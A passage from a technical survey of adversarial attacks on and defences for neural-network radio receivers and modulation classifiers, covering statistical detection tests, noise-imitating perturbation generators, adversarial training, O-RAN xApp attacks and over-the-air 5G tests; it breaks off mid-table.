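A receiver that detected an adversarial perturbation could ignore its network's output or switch to a conventional algorithm. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, proposed two early tests for detecting such perturbations. In their scenario, a jammer uses a neural network to find BPSK packets to jam, and a transmitter perturbs its own signal so that the network mistakes BPSK for something else. The tests would help the jammer detect the perturbation.

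The experiment used simulated BPSK, QPSK, 8-PSK and 16-QAM signals, each 1,024 samples (roughly 100 symbols) long. A fast-gradient perturbation of ±0.1 in each I and Q value reduced the classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to 48.2%.

### Power peaks and uncertain answers

The first test uses the peak-to-average power ratio:

PAPR = max |xₖ|² ÷ mean |xₖ|²

The typical peak-to-average ratio of a signal depends on its modulation. A channel that multiplies the whole signal by h scales the peak and the average equally, so the ratio stays the same. Echoes change the ratio because they add delayed copies of the signal.

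The second test uses the entropy of the classifier's outputs. The classifier gives each modulation a probability pᵢ, and the entropy measures how widely it spreads them:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With four modulations, the entropy H is 0 bits if the classifier is certain and 2 bits if it considers all four equally likely. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.08 bits, while 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.7 bits. Clean signals mostly produced near-certain answers, while answers for perturbed signals ranged from near-certain to highly uncertain.

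Both quantities also vary among clean signals, so Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller compared groups of signals using the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each group, let F(v) be the share of values at or below v. The test finds the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max |F₁(v) − F₂(v)|

The p-value is the probability that two samples from the same distribution would differ by at least this much. For two samples of n values each, it is roughly 2·exp(−nD²), so the same gap D is much stronger evidence in larger samples. The table gives some of the p-values for the power ratio.

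| Modulation | Attacked and clean, 50 signals each | Clean and clean, 50 each | Attacked and clean, 200 each | Clean and clean, 200 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 0.000028 | 0.0044 | 0.0000000015 | 0.99 |
| QPSK | 0.0004 | 0.24 | 0.00006 | 0.85 |
| 16-QAM | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.014 | 0.54 |

With 200 signals, the test easily separates attacked BPSK from clean BPSK. With 50, a receiver that raised an alarm whenever p fell below 0.01 would have raised a false alarm when comparing two sets of clean BPSK signals and missed the attack on 16-QAM. By the formula above, the gap between those two clean sets was about 0.35, slightly larger than the gap of about 0.32 between attacked and clean BPSK in the 200-signal test.

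If two samples have the same distribution, any p-value between 0 and 1 is about equally likely. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller instead read the p-value as the confidence that the distributions are the same, and expected it to be close to 1 for clean signals. When the distributions are the same, a value of 0.0044 or less turns up in 0.44% of comparisons. The chance of at least one such value in the sixteen clean comparisons they made across both tests is about 7%, so the 0.0044 may have been bad luck. To measure the false alarm rate, they would have had to repeat the clean comparison many times.

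The entropy test separated the groups far better. With 50 signals, its p-value for BPSK was about 10⁻²², so the attacked and clean values hardly overlapped. But Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller warn that transmission over a real channel could shift the outputs of a network trained on clean signals, which they did not test. They also used only a one-step attack. A stronger one might make the network confident in a wrong answer, which would make the entropy as low as for a clean signal.

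A follow-up suggests that this test works best on poorly defended networks. In *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training* (Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues, 2019), the classifier first learned to compress and reconstruct signals, which made it more robust to the fast gradient method. With 50 signals, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the outputs had given p-values close to zero for an ordinary network. For the more robust network, the p-values rose to 0.02 for BPSK, 0.16 for QPSK and 0.5 for 8-PSK, because the perturbations changed its outputs less and so left less evidence of an attack.

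Neither test can identify the cause of a change. A perturbation of ±0.1 in I and Q has the same magnitude, 0.14, at every sample, and so does a plain tone of equal power. If a signal has an average power of 1 and a peak amplitude of 2, either can raise the peak to 2.14 and the peak-to-average power ratio from 6.0 to about 6.5 dB. Wrong labels could also cause part of the difference. In their comparison of the whole dataset, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller grouped attacked signals by the network's predicted modulation, so the "BPSK" group could include perturbed QPSK. Interference that caused wrong predictions would mix the groups in the same way.

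### A generator that imitates noise

In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (2021), Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues designed perturbations to pass for noise. They trained one network, the generator, to turn a random input into a perturbation, and a second, the discriminator, to tell the generator's output from Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. They trained the generator both to cause errors at the receiver and to fool the discriminator. During training, they also rotated each perturbation by a random phase so that the attack would work at any phase.

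They measured the discriminator's success with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of its alarms that are correct) and recall R (the share of perturbations it catches):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

At a PSR of −6 dB, the score was 0.99 when the generator put no weight on fooling the discriminator. A moderate weight lowered the score to about 0.6 and made the perturbations only slightly less harmful. A weight ten times larger lowered it to 0.53 and made the attack much weaker, though it still caused many errors.

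If half of the examples are perturbations, guessing at random gives an F1 of 0.5. Calling everything a perturbation gives 0.67, because precision is 0.5 and recall is 1. The moderately disguised perturbations therefore reduced the discriminator's score below that of a detector that ignores its input. But this discriminator had only one hidden layer of 50 units and examined one short perturbation at a time, so a better detector might have found a pattern.

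There is also a theoretical limit to this kind of disguise. The generator knows neither the message nor the receiver's noise, so the average damage depends only on how often it produces each possible perturbation. If its outputs had exactly the distribution of Gaussian noise, they would do exactly as much damage as Gaussian noise. More generally, let a be the accuracy of the best possible detector on an even mix of single perturbations and noise samples. Then

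error rate under perturbations − error rate under noise ≤ 2a − 1

If the best detector were right 55% of the time, perturbations could add at most 10 percentage points to the error rate. This limit is weak in practice, because a link that loses one block in 10,000 under noise could still lose one in ten under such perturbations. Detection becomes easier with more examples. If the detector is right 55% of the time for both perturbations and noise, a majority vote over 1,000 independent examples will be right more than 99% of the time.

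The discriminator examined perturbations by themselves, which a real receiver can rarely do. During data symbols, the perturbation is mixed with a message the receiver doesn't yet know. The receiver can subtract the signal and examine what remains only during pilots and other known symbols.

### Subtracting a fixed perturbation

Known symbols also provide a defence against a universal perturbation. If the receiver knows the transmitted block xᵢ and the same δ arrives every time, the difference between the received and the known block is

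eᵢ = δ + nᵢ

where nᵢ is noise. Averaging N differences leaves δ unchanged but divides the noise power by N. Bahramali and colleagues used 10,000 pilot signals, which lowers the noise by 40 dB. If the perturbation was originally 10 dB weaker than the noise, the remaining error in the estimate is 30 dB weaker than the perturbation, so subtracting the estimate removes 99.9% of the perturbation's power.

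If the perturbation varies, averaging finds only the mean δ̄ of the set. Subtracting it leaves an average power of

mean ‖δᵢ‖² − ‖δ̄‖²

If the perturbations are so similar that their mean, δ̄, contains 90% of the power, subtracting it still removes most of the attack. If they differ enough to cancel one another, δ̄ is close to zero and subtracting it removes almost nothing. In the experiments, the first generator's outputs were so alike that averaging pilots defeated them. Bahramali and colleagues then rewarded the generator for making successive perturbations different, and the same defence failed.

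They also tested subtraction on a modulation classifier with a normal accuracy of 69%. With the defence, accuracy was 67% against a fixed perturbation and 23% against the varied set. In the second case, the defender subtracted the output of a generator it had trained itself. This could add a second unwanted signal, so the defence may have caused part of the drop in accuracy.

Simple averaging works only if the perturbation's phase stays the same. If the phase changes randomly from one pilot block to the next, even a fixed pattern averages to zero. The receiver could avoid this by averaging products:

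R = (1/N) Σ eᵢeᵢᴴ

eᵢᴴ is the conjugate transpose of eᵢ. A rotation multiplies eᵢ by a phase factor and eᵢᴴ by its inverse, so the two factors cancel. A fixed pattern therefore appears in R as one unusually strong direction, and a varied set with few independent patterns appears as several. But a steady tone also adds one strong direction to R. Such a direction shows that something other than thermal noise is present, but the receiver would still have to determine what it is.

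### Attacks on learned transmitters and receivers

Bahramali and colleagues tested undetectability on an autoencoder communication system, in which a transmitter network and a receiver network learn a signalling scheme together. The transmitter turns each message into a short series of signal values, and the receiver learns to recover the message from the noisy signal. A common test system sends one of 16 messages, or four bits, in seven complex values.

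Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, attacked this system with a universal perturbation computed from ten random messages. The perturbation raised the block error rate by orders of magnitude and did more damage than Gaussian jamming of equal power. A perturbation computed on a different network and randomly shifted also did more damage than the jamming.

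The comparison system was BPSK with a (7,4) Hamming code, a simple conventional code that is about as reliable as the autoencoder under ordinary noise. At a PSR of −6 dB, the conventional receiver made roughly as many block errors under the perturbation as under Gaussian jamming. The perturbation's extra harm therefore depended on the neural receiver. Like belief propagation, the Hamming code may still be especially vulnerable to perturbations in other directions.

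In November 2026, Ho, Lang and colleagues reported a stronger attack in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*. They used a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best of a set of candidate perturbations for up to 250 rounds. At a PSR of −2 dB and a moderate noise level, the perturbation spoiled about 20% of blocks on the four-bit system, compared with about 0.9% for Gaussian jamming. On a three-bit system at −6 dB, the rates were about 0.1% for the perturbation and about 0.001% for jamming.

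Ho and colleagues also applied a perturbation from one autoencoder, unchanged, to four others. At −6 dB, block error rates rose from about 2.5% to between 7.4% and 8.7%, including on a convolutional network with a very different design. They conclude that the perturbation exploits features common to different receivers.

However, the comparison needs a control with random jamming. At the noise level used (4 dB per message bit), the noise is only about 1.6 dB below the signal for a (7,4) code under the usual definitions. Random jamming at −6 dB would increase the total noise by about 1.3 dB. For the Hamming code, this increase would make block errors three to four times as frequent, which is about what Ho and colleagues observed. The transferred perturbation may have done little more than random noise would.

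Two other papers describe their attacks on autoencoders as hard to detect, but neither tested them on a separate detector. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack on Intelligent End-to-End Autoencoder-based Communication System*, plotted the clean and perturbed waveforms and judged the attack covert because the curves almost overlapped. They made the perturbation as strong as the noise at an SNR of 8 dB, so its amplitude should have been about 40% of the signal's, which makes such a close overlap surprising.

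*Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) simulates four attackers, each with 16 antennas and its own target receiver. One network sets the attackers' power to limit how much each one disturbs the others' targets, and another generates perturbations suited to the current channel. The paper measures undetectability by the distance between the clean and attacked signals at the receiver, which is the size of whatever the attackers added. A weak attack therefore scores well regardless of its shape, and a real receiver has no clean copy for comparison.

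### Rejecting, flagging and cleaning signals

More recent defences build the test into the classifier. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, allow a modulation classifier to refuse an answer. They take the numbers from the network's last feature layer, ξ, and pass them to a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that compares its input with stored training examples ξᵢ. Its score for each modulation has the form

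S(ξ) = Σ aᵢ exp(−γ‖ξ − ξᵢ‖²) + b

where the weights aᵢ and the constants γ and b come from training. Each exponential shrinks quickly with distance, so an input unlike any stored example tends to score low for every modulation. The system rejects a signal if its highest score is below a threshold.

The researchers set this threshold so that the system rejected 10% of the clean signals it would otherwise have classified correctly. They then used full knowledge of the network, the support vector machine and the threshold to attack the system with universal perturbations computed from 50 signals. When the perturbation was as strong as the noise, the system's accuracy was almost 20% higher than that of an undefended network under an attack designed for it.

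In *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers use a single network for both detection and classification. A vision transformer cuts the signal into short pieces and represents each as a list of numbers. An extra list, the classification token, collects information from all the pieces and determines the modulation. The new design adds a second such list, the indicator token, which classifies the signal as clean or attacked.

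The network trains on a clean version and a PGD-attacked version of each signal, and its loss gives detection nine times the weight of classification. The test attacks are designed to cause both a wrong modulation label and a "clean" verdict, so they are a reasonable challenge to the detector. But half of the 2,000 test signals are attacked, a far higher share than most receivers would encounter.

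Liu and colleagues' denoiser, which improved accuracy under attack in the modulation experiments, tries to repair every signal and issues no alarm. A "start time" controls how strongly it cleans. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent at four settings, from light to heavy cleaning. The PGD limits are the largest change allowed to any I or Q value.

| Start time | Clean signals | PGD, limit 0.1 | PGD, limit 0.2 |
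|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 80.4 | 37.9 | 34.1 |
| 0.85 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 37.1 |
| 0.80 | 53.5 | 45.0 | 38.6 |
| 0.70 | 37.7 | 39.0 | 36.7 |

With the heaviest cleaning, the classifier was about equally inaccurate on clean and attacked signals, because the denoiser had removed nearly all of the perturbation's effect along with much of what distinguishes one modulation from another. Liu and colleagues used a setting of 0.85 for their main comparison because it gave a reasonable balance. At that setting, accuracy on clean signals was still 10.2% higher, in relative terms, than with adversarial training, and training the denoiser took about a twelfth of the computing time.

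They describe no attack computed through the denoiser and the classifier together. Filters became much less effective against modulation attacks that accounted for them, and the same could happen to the denoiser. A receiver could also treat it as a warning sign when the denoiser removes a lot from the signal, but the denoiser would also remove a lot when a neighbour's packet interfered.

### The missing comparison

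Most of these methods learn or measure a difference between perturbed and harmless inputs, so what a detection means depends on which harmless examples were used.

| Test | Harmless examples | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Power ratio and output entropy | Clean signals | Perturbed signals |
| Discriminator | Gaussian noise | Perturbations without a signal |
| Neural rejection | Clean signals, used to set the threshold | Signals with a universal perturbation |
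| Indicator token | Clean signals | Signals perturbed for classifier and detector |

None of the ten studies of detection, defence and autoencoder attacks discussed here includes real interference as a third class. A detector can therefore do very well in any of these tests and still treat a neighbour's transmission of equal power as an attack. This might be acceptable for neural rejection, because a classifier should also reject inputs that ordinary interference has made unfamiliar, but it would be a serious fault in a receiver that has to decide whether it is under attack.

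One dataset in the indicator-token study comes closest, because it contains impulsive noise. But clean and attacked signals both contain it, so the network never has to distinguish it from a perturbation. The researchers also suppress the noise first, with a median filter and a rule that discards unusually large samples. The harmless noise given to NoiFi, the Wi-Fi detector in the previous section, did include spikes and small patches, but they were synthetic.

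A suitable experiment would record Wi-Fi packets, tones, pulses and chirps with the same receiver, scale each to the power of the perturbations, and add them to the same signals. The detector would then classify each result as clean, interfered with or attacked. Some types of interference should appear only in the test, since a deployed receiver will meet signals that its designers didn't record. The experiment should also include noise with the perturbation's spectrum. Otherwise a detector could succeed by measuring out-of-band energy, a clue that band-limited attacks already remove.

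### Alarms when attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a receiver examines 10,000 windows of signal, of which 10 contain an attack. A detector that catches 90% of attacks finds 9 of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990 windows, it also raises about 100 false alarms. Only 9 of the roughly 109 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

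In general, if a share π of windows is under attack, the detector catches a share d of those and raises false alarms on a share f of the rest, the probability that an alarm is right is

dπ / [dπ + f(1 − π)]

For half of the alarms in this example to be correct, the false alarm rate f would have to be about 0.09%. The neural rejection system rejects 10% of the clean signals that could be classified correctly. If f were also 10%, there would be about 999 false alarms alongside the 9 correct ones. At a sampling rate of 10 MHz, 10,000 windows of 1,024 samples last about one second, so a receiver that reacted to every alarm would react about 1,000 times a second.

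Interference makes this worse if the designers measured f only on clean signals. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 windows contain a neighbour's packet and the detector mistakes half of them for attacks. It raises 250 false alarms on those windows, about 95 false alarms on clean windows, and 9 correct alarms, so 2.5% of its alarms are correct. Accuracy on an even mix of clean and attacked signals would not reveal this problem.

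Rare attacks are also hard to detect by comparing groups of signals. If only a tenth of the signals in a group are attacked, the expected gap between its distribution and a clean one is a tenth of what it would be if all were attacked. A gap of 0.32, which the power-ratio test detected easily with 200 signals, would shrink to 0.032. Reaching a p-value of 0.01 would take about 5,000 signals in each group. The test is therefore better suited to sustained attacks than to isolated perturbed packets.

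Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but only if the false alarms are independent. If they were, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce alarms in three successive clean windows one time in a million. But a neighbour's millisecond-long packet covers about ten windows, and whatever made the detector mistake the first window for an attack would probably affect the others too.

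### Further evidence a receiver could use

A receiver could look beyond a single window and check whether the unwanted signal repeats, where it comes from and whether it harms some receivers more than others. Researchers have measured some of this evidence, but none of the studies above tests whether it distinguishes attacks from ordinary interference.

A universal perturbation repeats, so a receiver could detect it by averaging, even without knowing the data. In Sandler and colleagues' transmissions, the pattern was 14 dB weaker than the signal and 1,024 samples long. Averaging 250 successive blocks of that length would weaken the random data by 24 dB and leave the pattern unchanged, making the pattern 10 dB stronger than the remaining data. This would take about 26 milliseconds at a 10 MHz sample rate, and the phase would have to stay steady throughout. Bahramali and colleagues tested averaging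 as a way to remove perturbations, but not to identify them.

Ordinary signals repeat too. Wi-Fi packets start with the same preamble, and many satellite-navigation jammers repeat a chirp. A more suspicious sign would be a waveform that belongs to no known standard and repeats at exactly the input length of the receiver's neural network. An attacker could avoid this repetition by using a varied set of perturbations.

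The direction of arrival distinguishes a transmitter's signal from thermal noise, which has no common direction across the antennas. If two antennas are a distance s apart, a signal from a distant source at angle θ reaches them with a phase difference of 2πs·sin θ/λ, where λ is the wavelength. The *PyJama* receivers used the same kind of spatial information to cancel jamming. Jiang and colleagues include the angle of arrival in their model of the attackers' channels, but they don't test whether it can reveal an attack. Direction alone wouldn't distinguish a malicious jammer from a neighbour's router, since each has a direction. It also can't reveal that a transmitter is perturbing its own signal, because the perturbation and the signal arrive together.

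Dependence on the model may be a more specific clue. A perturbation computed for one network often does less harm to another, as the band-limited modulation attacks did, while strong interference should degrade most networks. A receiver could run several different networks and look for a signal that affects one unusually badly. The evidence comes from transfer tests, though, none of which used this difference for detection. An attacker could weaken the clue by computing the perturbation on several networks at once. Ho and colleagues did this with up to 14 substitute autoencoders, and generally caused more errors on an unknown target with ten than with four.

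Comparing a neural receiver with a conventional one might work better, because they differ more than two networks do. Sadeghi and Larsson found such a difference for the Hamming code, and perturbations aimed at a neural channel decoder transferred only weakly to belief propagation. A receiver could decode each block with both methods and use a checksum to see which attempts failed. If blocks that only one method decodes were normally split evenly between the two, the neural method would fail on nine or more of ten such blocks by chance about 1% of the time.

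When a neural and a conventional decoder disagree, which one fails could help identify the cause. In the channel-decoder experiments, bursts damaged a conventional decoder more than a neural one, while PGD seemed to do the reverse. A failure in only the neural decoder could therefore point to an attack, and a failure in only the conventional decoder to bursts. But a neural receiver might also fail alone on some ordinary interference missing from its training, and no one can set a reliable threshold without measuring how often that happens.

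## Whether robustness trained in simulation holds in real radios

Some defences make a network resist computed perturbations in simulation. To be useful in a deployed radio, the network must also resist them when a transmitter sends them through a real channel to real hardware. The same training might also help against ordinary interference. Each of these claims needs its own test, and most existing tests cover only simulation.

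### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise a network's average loss on clean signals. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst perturbed version of each signal:

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is the correct label for signal xᵢ, and ‖δᵢ‖∞ is the largest change to any I or Q value. The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, which PGD approximates, and the defender's is the outer minimum. Each weight update changes which perturbations fool the network, so the defender has to compute new ones for every batch. With seven PGD steps, training needs about eight times as many gradient computations as usual.

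The formula doesn't depend on where δ comes from. If the search found the true maximum, no other added signal within the limit, such as a weak tone or part of a neighbour's packet, could cause a higher loss on the training signals. In this narrow sense, adversarial training covers natural interference.

In *SafeAMC* (2021), Maroto and colleagues applied this training to two modulation classifiers, a small convolutional network called VT_CNN2_BF and a larger ResNet. They used RML2018.01a, a public dataset of more than 2.5 million signals in 24 modulations. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the attack at a PSR of −20 dB.

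| Network | Training | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, then noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT_CNN2_BF | Ordinary | 45.2 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| VT_CNN2_BF | Adversarial, −20 dB | 37.2 | 25.1 | 26.8 |
| VT_CNN2_BF | Adversarial, −15 dB | 32.4 | 27.8 | 28.8 |
| ResNet | Ordinary | 60.8 | 17.7 | 25.1 |
| ResNet | Adversarial, −20 dB | 36.1 | 32.5 | 32.8 |
| ResNet | Adversarial, −15 dB | 31.2 | 30.0 | 29.6 |

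Random guessing would score about 4%, so the attack reduced the ordinary VT_CNN2_BF to close to chance, and adversarial training restored a good part of its accuracy. The trade-off was much worse for ResNet. Training at −20 dB raised its accuracy under attack by 14.8 percentage points but lowered its accuracy on clean signals by 24.7 points. The adversarially trained ResNet would therefore be more accurate overall than the ordinary one only if an attacker perturbed more than about 63% of the signals. For VT_CNN2_BF, the break-even point is about 29%.

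Some of this loss of accuracy may come from training the network to ignore a real difference between modulations. On the older RML2016.10a dataset, the adversarially trained network could no longer tell 16-QAM from 64-QAM. Maroto and colleagues suspect that the perturbations were strong enough to turn one into the other, which agrees with the constellation calculation for those modulations. They suggest setting a different limit on perturbation power for each modulation.

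The test in the last column, which they call "security", uses no radio. It only adds Gaussian noise after the attack, like the noise test in their earlier paper. Fading, phase rotation and timing errors usually weaken a perturbation, so the defence might well look better over the air. But the strongest attack in the tests had a PSR of −15 dB, slightly weaker than the −14 dB perturbations that Sandler and colleagues transmitted across a room. At −15 dB, the VT_CNN2_BF trained at −20 dB classified only 13.7% of signals correctly.

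### Perturbations that make physical sense

Perturbations against ordinarily trained networks mostly do not move symbols towards the nearest points of the target modulation. Maroto and colleagues found that adversarial training changes this. They repeated their BPSK test on two signals, with VT_CNN2_BF trained once ordinarily and once adversarially on the same sixteen simulated modulations.

Against the adversarially trained network, the perturbation visibly moved the QPSK signal's symbols towards the two BPSK points. This didn't fool the network, although a smaller shift in that direction fooled the ordinary one. QPSK was still the correct label, because a perturbation at −20 dB is far too weak to turn QPSK into BPSK by the maximum-likelihood standard.

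The other signal was already BPSK, so the ideal perturbation would have removed noise by pulling every symbol towards its BPSK point. The ordinary network's perturbation moved the symbols in seemingly random directions. The adversarially trained network's perturbation reduced the spread along the Q axis but not along the I axis. Maroto and colleagues explain that only two of the sixteen modulations have almost no Q component, so the lack of one is an especially useful clue.

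They expect features like these to carry over better to new channels, but leave testing this to future work. The expectation is reasonable because a network that relies on the positions of symbols should be less sensitive to, for example, the transmitter's filter than one that relies on the shape of the waveform between them.

Moving each symbol to the nearest constellation point is optimal when the only disturbance is Gaussian noise. A steady interfering tone instead adds an offset of constant length and rotating direction, which turns each point into a ring. A network that has learned to recognise round clouds of points won't necessarily recognise rings. The conventional turbo decoder had a similar problem in the burst experiments, because its noise model was physically sensible but wrong for radar pulses.

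The min-max formula doesn't help much here either. A tone's I and Q values never exceed its amplitude, so a tone at −23 dB stays within the limit of a sign-based attack at −20 dB. If PGD finds the worst case, VT_CNN2_BF should classify at least a quarter of signals correctly under any such tone. But a tone that weak would probably do little harm to the ordinary network, which starts from a higher accuracy. Interference usually becomes a problem at much higher power, where the training gives no guarantee.

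A direct test would train three copies of the same network: one ordinarily, one adversarially, and one with Gaussian noise as strong as the adversarial perturbations. The noise-trained copy is needed because almost any disturbance during training might improve robustness. Each copy would then be tested on recorded signals with recorded Wi-Fi packets, tones and pulses added at powers from −20 to 0 dB relative to the signal. The test should compare accuracy under interference rather than the drop from clean accuracy, because a network that starts at 31% can't fall as far as one that starts at 61%.

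### Attacks combined with a change of dataset

Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, tested modulation classifiers on an attack and new signals at the same time. They trained on RML2016.10a and tested on RML2018.01a, using the seven modulations the two datasets share. They chose the second dataset because its channel simulation is far more challenging. They made no recordings of their own, so the experiment tests a shift between two public datasets, not a move from simulation to a working radio.

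Their training has two stages. The first is meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that adapt quickly to a new attack. Each training task pairs an attack method with a substitute network on which to compute the perturbations. The classifier takes a trial step on some of the task's signals:

θ′ = θ − α∇L_support(θ)

The algorithm then measures the loss of the adapted weights θ′ on the task's other signals and uses the result to improve the starting weights:

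θ ← θ − β∇L_query(θ′)

The second stage is domain adaptation, which uses a few labelled and many unlabelled signals from the new dataset. A second network learns to predict which dataset a signal came from, using the classifier's internal features. The classifier learns to label signals correctly while making that prediction fail, so its features depend less on the differences between the datasets.

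The table gives error rates, in per cent, on attacked signals from the new dataset. The last two columns use ten labelled signals per modulation.

| Training on the first dataset | No adaptation | Ordinary fine-tuning | Domain adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 79.5 | 77.1 |
| Clean signals | 79.6 | 63.8 | 56.1 |
| Adversarial | 66.0 | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| Adversarial meta-learning | 53.6 | 45.2 | 39.1 |

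Guessing at random among seven modulations is wrong 85.7% of the time, so before it adapted, the network trained on clean signals was barely better than guessing. Both stages help, but the best system still misclassified almost two in five signals.

Owfi and colleagues describe their test attacks as completely unseen, although the classifier had been trained on every attack method used in the test. They combined five methods with eleven substitute networks, used 50 of the 55 combinations for training and kept five for testing. Each method occurs in eleven combinations, so holding out five could not remove any method from the training set. The dataset and the five test combinations were new.

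Every result in the comparison was measured under attack. Adversarial training reduced the error rate after the shift from 79.6% to 66.0%, but this could be because the networks resisted the attack or because they learned features that suit the new dataset better. Testing the same networks on unattacked signals from RML2018.01a would separate the two explanations and check the expectation in *SafeAMC* that robust features transfer better.

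### Classifiers for shared spectrum

Wi-Fi and cellular networks share some frequencies, so a device may need to tell their signals apart. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, attacked classifiers that distinguish Wi-Fi, 4G and 5G, as well as a modulation classifier. They generated the Wi-Fi and cellular signals in MATLAB and added only Gaussian noise.

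A fast-gradient perturbation at a PSR of about −12 dB reduced a recurrent network's accuracy from about 91% to 12.8%. Shifting the perturbation by even one sample weakened the attack considerably, though it still reduced accuracy more than noise of equal power did.

The clean accuracy may be inflated. Each input was a window of 512 samples, and each window started one sample after the previous one. If Zhang and colleagues split the windows randomly between training and testing, most test windows would have overlapped almost completely with training windows.

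The two-step defence was tested on the modulation signals in RML2016.10a. One network estimates which of four strengths, including zero, the perturbation has, then passes the signal to a classifier trained for that strength. The estimator was right 72% of the time, and when wrong it was usually off by only one level. It treated 31% of clean signals as attacked, but this did little harm because another classifier still tried to recognise them. At high SNR, accuracy was about 76% on clean signals and about 60% under fast-gradient attacks, including one that reduced the undefended network's accuracy to about 10%.

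That strongest attack was limited to ε = 0.005. Zhang and colleagues equate ε = 0.002 with a PSR of −10 dB, so ε = 0.005 corresponds to about −2 dB. A well-aimed perturbation of that strength could turn QPSK into BPSK, so 60% accuracy is surprisingly high. One explanation is that the perturbations revealed the correct labels. The attack computes each perturbation from the signal's correct label, and the defence trains on perturbations computed with the original, undefended network. If the test perturbations also came from that network, as the description suggests, the defended classifiers could have learned to recognise patterns associated with each label. An attacker who computed perturbations through the estimator and the new classifiers would remove this clue.

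The defence also depended on knowing the attack's type and strength. Adversarial training at a strength very different from the attacker's could make a classifier perform worse than ordinary training would. Training on fast-gradient perturbations improved accuracy by only 8% under DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Retraining on DeepFool perturbations raised accuracy to 57% at high SNR. Ordinary interference differs from both attacks, and the estimator would have to classify a neighbour's packet as one of its four attack levels.

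Maroto, Owfi, Zhang and their colleagues provide evidence that defences can work in simulation against attacks similar to those used in training. None of them sent a perturbation over the air to a defended classifier or tested a defence against interference from other devices.

### A defended classifier on a mobile-network testbed

Open radio access networks (O-RAN) let mobile operators combine base-station equipment and software from different suppliers. A central controller runs third-party applications, called xApps, that adjust the network within 10 milliseconds to one second. Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, built such a network from software-defined radios and tested an xApp that detects jamming. If the xApp finds a jammer, the base station switches to a more robust modulation and code; otherwise,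 the base station uses the fastest setting available.

One classifier was trained on 10,000 spectrograms and another on performance measurements such as throughput and block error rate. Half of the spectrograms showed only the uplink signal, and the other half also showed a steady tone that a third radio transmitted over the air. Both classifiers were about 98% accurate.

A malicious xApp carried out the attack by altering data in the controller's database. The radio channel had no effect on the perturbations because they were never transmitted. At the highest strength, ε = 0.1, accuracy fell to 0% for spectrograms and 3.7% for performance measurements. *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (Sapavath, Kim and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used the same kind of attack on a simulated network. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar and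 colleagues, 2025) later used universal perturbations to attack such a classifier on a similar testbed, without access to its weights.

Chiejina and colleagues defended their classifiers with distillation, in which a "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a "teacher" with the same structure. A temperature T softens the teacher's probabilities:

Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i. With scores of 5 and 0, the first class has a probability of 99% at T = 1 but only 62% at T = 10. The student therefore learns how strongly the teacher favours each class, instead of only which answer is correct.

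Distillation restored accuracy to 96% for spectrograms and 98.3% for performance measurements. Adversarial training did much worse, but Chiejina and colleagues trained only at ε = 0.02, a fifth of the strongest attack's limit.

Such a complete recovery needs stronger tests. Distillation can cause gradient masking, which made the first attack on the neural 5G receivers fail. Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation in image recognition with an attack designed to avoid this problem. Chiejina and colleagues used only the fast gradient method and five steps of PGD, and they list Carlini and Wagner's attack among those still to try.

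They also measured the attacks' effect on the working network. A device sent data for 180 seconds, and the jammer transmitted during the second half. The attacks reduced throughput and increased block errors, while the distilled classifiers kept throughput close to its attack-free level. The fast gradient method did slightly more damage than PGD, apparently because PGD took longer to alter the latest data. An attack that is stronger in simulation can therefore be weaker when it has to run in real time.

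This experiment shows a defended classifier working on hardware, with real jamming and an attack inside the controller. It provides little evidence about natural interference, because the classifiers were trained and tested on the same kind of strong, steady tone. Chiejina and colleagues say that detecting weaker jammers needs more research. A neighbour's traffic would be an even harder test, because it resembles the wanted signal more than a tone does.

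### Neural receivers on real 5G signals

In the experiments below, researchers tested neural receivers on real 5G signals without adversarial perturbations. The results show how well training in simulation prepares a network for ordinary conditions.

In *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a Digital Twin-Driven Site-Specific Neural Receiver*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 5G signals between software-defined radios in an L-shaped corridor. They compared a conventional receiver with two neural receivers, one trained on standard simulated channels and the other on channels simulated from a 3D model of the corridor. The table gives the average data rate in megabits per second at three of the five test positions.

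| Receiver | Position 1, line of sight | Position 4, around the corner | Position 5, around the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
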